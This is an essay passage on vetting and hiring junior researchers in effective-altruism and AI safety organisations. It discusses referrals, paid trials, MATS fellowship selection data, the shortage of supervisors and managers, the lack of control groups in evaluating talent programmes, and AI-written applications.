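Referrals are the remedy that needs the least extra work. In the invented round, 16 suitable people pass the review and two get jobs, which leaves 14 whom the employer has already spent two hours assessing. Open Philanthropy offered to put some of its strongest rejected applicants in touch with other employers, but when Muehlhauser wrote about this, it was too early to say how many had found jobs that way. Ball wanted employers to go further and try shared databases and people who had narrowly missed out in earlier rounds before advertising a job. A hiring manager called Peter replied that a database is a useful supplement, but that someone still has to screen the people in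 it, and that open rounds give a chance to those without contacts. A sensible compromise is to invite people who narrowly missed out before to skip the first stage of an open round. This saves the employer little time if they are a small share of the applicants, but it protects them from another bad CV screen.

A shared assessment service would go further. Aird's list of 19 ways to help junior researchers, in MichaelA (2021), *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, includes an equivalent of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Aird thought it could resolve most vetting constraints if it ran efficiently and employers trusted it. That would be difficult because EA research employers are few and want different things, whereas programming is a large profession with fairly standard skills. The most valid methods are also specific to a job,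 so a common test would be better at replacing the first screen than the final choice. Unlike a small employer, the service could follow hundreds of candidates, including rejected ones, and learn which scores predicted performance. The commenter from ACE suggested a central body because her own organisation was too small to get useful data from experiments.

Paid trials reveal the most about candidates, but they take up supervisors' time and are the hardest to expand. Open Philanthropy paid its trialists a salary and offered three months' severance to those it did not hire. The trialists still found the programme more stressful than Open Philanthropy had expected, and it did not plan to run another on that scale soon. EAF ran one-week trials and considered four-week ones, but a commenter objected that few people with jobs could take a month off for a 50% chance of an offer. Giving What We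 Can's 11-hour trial is easier to fit around a job, but it can't show how someone develops over two months.

Specialist recruiters could take over the administration and improve the tests. Rowe thinks the job needs someone who can manage a large project, analyse data and understand the field, and reports that searches for such people have consistently failed to find strong candidates. Good recruiters also tend to move into research or management. Rowe concedes that large companies struggle with hiring too, despite strong incentives to get it right, so only small improvements may be possible. A recruiter would be most useful to an organisation that hires often and has managers with time for new staff. One that hires a single junior person a year would probably do better to borrow a tested process.

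## Assessment and supervision in AI safety hiring

Much of the recent argument about junior researchers concerns AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Newcomers often enter it through research fellowships, training programmes that usually last a few months. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026.

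### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The best recent evidence about employers comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted in late 2025 for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies, mostly about technical research but also about governance. *AI safety talent needs in 2026*, the resulting write-up, summarizes impressions without giving counts, so it is unclear how many of the 23 held each view.

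Teichman concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more, so organisations are extremely selective and mostly hire experienced people who can work alone. The exceptions were some large organisations that had room to grow but could not get approval for new posts.

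This is direct evidence of a supervision constraint, and it contradicts the claim in the vetting explanation that employers have room for more juniors. It also fits Todd's 2020 view that organisational capacity was a main limit. MATS trains juniors for these employers, so it has an interest in how people see the job market, but reporting a shortage of places for juniors does little to serve that interest.

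Employers also need to be surer of a junior hire when supervision is scarce. Suppose a successful hire is worth 100 units of work, and an unsuccessful one wastes supervision worth 25. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%, where the expected gain (0.2 × 100) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 25). If senior time is so scarce that the wasted supervision is worth 100 units, the chance has to be above 50%, and if it is worth 300, above 75%.

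An applicant with a 60% chance of success would therefore get a job in the first two cases but not in the third. Better assessment could help in the third case. If a longer test showed that half of these applicants had a 90% chance and the other half 30%, the employer could hire from the better half. A shortage of supervisors can thus make assessment more valuable. Better assessment can fill posts that an anxious employer would have left empty, but it can't create more places than the supervisors can handle.

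Some employers seem to leave posts empty rather than risk a wrong hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Some interviewees described employers who were open about this preference. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. But the career changers had 15 years' experience on average, and most came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so their frustrations may not be typical of juniors.

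### How a fellowship tests people

Teichman's interviewees trusted their experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than any other evidence, even publications, credentials or interviews. A fellowship lets someone without contacts get such an endorsement, because a mentor watches them do research for months and employers can later ask the mentor about it.

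Applicants to the MATS programme starting in January 2027 first filled in a general application and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those applying for experimental research could then face a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors reviewed the remaining candidates, often with their own interviews and tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. A matching process combined these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

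The main research period at MATS lasts 12 weeks. About 75% of fellows then continue for another six to 12 months, and MATS chooses them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. The two periods together are far longer than the two months Open Philanthropy usually needed to tell whether its trialists suited the work. But some of Teichman's interviewees thought three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which could test four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

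Fellowships still need scarce senior time, because their mentors are senior researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that the mentors are unpaid volunteers and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Fellowships have the advantage that several employers can use one mentor's judgement, whereas a private work trial informs only the employer that runs it.

MATS reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data published outside its own website, so roughly one applicant in 18 got an offer. The analysis calls for some caution because its origin is uncertain, but it is unusually detailed. A commercial coding test predicted who got into the programme in three cohorts, but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Everything in the applications together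 explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three earlier cohorts. Range restriction probably lowers these figures, since only people who got in have ratings.

A small natural experiment suggests that the main application score missed some good candidates. In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people to the mentors for their high coding scores, although their main scores were too low to advance them. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the analysis, reports that mentors ranked five of these 14, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. However, since the coding test does not predict later ratings, these five may have been better at impressing mentors than at research.

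Teichman's report recommends that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation covering qualities such as research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence. In the MATS data, though, mentors' scores for four separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that they all reflect a general impression of the fellow. An employer might therefore learn little more from a longer evaluation form than that the mentor thinks the fellow is good, though this would still be useful if the employer knew how often the mentor says so.

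### What job placement figures leave out

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in the year, it reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The two groups differ, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean a decline. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found, in preliminary results, that around 80% were still in the field. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which Clay considered inefficient.

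None of these numbers shows what would have happened to the same people without a fellowship. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) reviewed published evidence from 17 programmes and found that none had compared participants with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so programmes may be presenting the results of good selection as the effect of their training.

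A job placement adds a researcher to the field only if the employer could not have found someone equally good. Thomas-Walters found nothing published on this by any of the 17 programmes. A commenter pointed out that a programme's selection process is valuable even if its training isn't, because it saves employers the cost of searching. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. On this view, the strongest case for fellowships may be that they vet candidates for employers.

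Thomas-Walters proposed using records the programmes already hold to compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so if many more of the first group work in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship probably made the difference, which would mean the field is losing researchers by turning away people just below the cutoff. If the rejected group did just as well, it would suggest that able people find another way in. Most cohorts are too small for this test, so the programmes would have to pool their data.

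Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers faster, and that admitting applicants at random could waste mentors' time when, in his view, only a few years remain before human-level AI. This is a reasonable objection to the randomised trial another commenter had suggested, but not to Thomas-Walters's design, which doesn't change who is admitted. A better objection came from someone at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps. They argued that a programme with 15 places exists mostly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that evaluators would learn little about those three by comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th.

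The ML4Good commenter thought people near the bottom of the admitted group rarely turned out to be among the best. However, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a strict cutoff will exclude some people who would have done very well.

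Żurek found that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, yet many also admit fewer people than they have room for. This is some of the best evidence in AI safety for a vetting constraint, because a programme with spare places could take more people if it were confident in them. A shortage of applicants who meet the standard could also explain the unfilled places, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without records of what happened to rejected applicants.

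### Selecting researchers when managers are scarce

In August 2025, Clay objected that AI safety's training programmes choose people for research ability even though the field needs other skills more. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, three of them for non-researchers. Employers then treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment when they hire managers, policy staff and founders. Someone in the top 6% of researchers might narrowly miss a fellowship but be in the top 1% at government work, and selecting for research ability would exclude them.

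Someone with long experience of hiring replied that they would still choose a former researcher over an outside manager for a technical team, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. That seems right for leading research, but less so for finance, communications or running events. The same person's experience also suggests that vetting is fragile. They had hired four people who looked less committed to EA on paper, and thought two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs had not understood what made them stand out.

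Clay's objection matters for junior researchers because the supervision shortage is partly a shortage of managers. Żurek notes that research managers are especially hard to find, and that a good one need not be a great researcher. If employers and fellowships overlook people who could manage, the juniors those people might have managed go unhired too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the hiring side described screening questions that reward familiarity with the community, such as attending its events, over professional competence. Poor vetting of senior candidates may therefore be one reason there are too few supervisors for junior ones.

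### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' message

The lack of managers was also central to the dispute that Nick started in February 2026 over 80,000 Hours' call for more people. Conor Barnes blamed limited management capacity and also pointed out that many useful jobs lie outside EA organisations, which 80,000 Hours mostly does not feature in its top career reviews. Ula Zarosa, another commenter, argued that an organisation that hires faster than it can find valuable work will achieve less per dollar.

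Nick replied that if management is the limit, funders should pay for middle managers, induction and training. An employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick the one who needs the least supervision, but an employer facing a real emergency would train people, as technology companies did when demand surged during the pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because a large company can absorb a few bad hires more easily than a team of ten. Nick's point about funding is still the strongest on that side, since Barnes's explanation describes a problem that money could at least partly solve.

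Ebenezer Dukakis compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement was accurate, but the other customers may never come back. Dukakis wanted people to know what to expect, not for the advertising to stop. This is a fair demand, and publishing the number of applicants and offers for each kind of role would do much to meet it.

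Another participant, Anaeli V., claimed that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse, which is probably too strong. If an employer used structured interviews, which have a validity of 0.42, the top scorer out of 300 random applicants would on average be about a third of a standard deviation better than the top scorer out of 30. The employer gains something from the extra 270 applications, but the applicants bear most of the burden.

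### What AI tools have changed

AI has made applications easier to produce and harder to trust. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that AI-written applications were a growing problem, as were CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine. Some applicants could not discuss the experience on their CVs when a recruiter called. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reported reading times elsewhere ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate, so reading 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours. If written answers become less informative, employers have to rely more on live tests and references, which are harder for outsiders to get.

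AI can also do some of the reading. According to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS used language models to screen applications for its summer 2026 programme and then score them against set criteria. Applicants whom a mentor ranked scored higher than those whom no mentor ranked in 82% of pairings. This overstates the score's accuracy, because applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor. Among applicants who did reach one, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is therefore useful for a first sift but weak for choosing between finalists. Żurek heard that people who run fellowships are usually very sceptical of AI review, except for rejecting obvious mismatches.

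Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of the coding and routine experiments, though most technical teams at the time still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research programme. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors tended to accept. The forecast dates from late 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the change may come sooner. Employers would then need to judge whether a junior can choose good questions and spot an AI system's mistakes, which a short coding test does not show.
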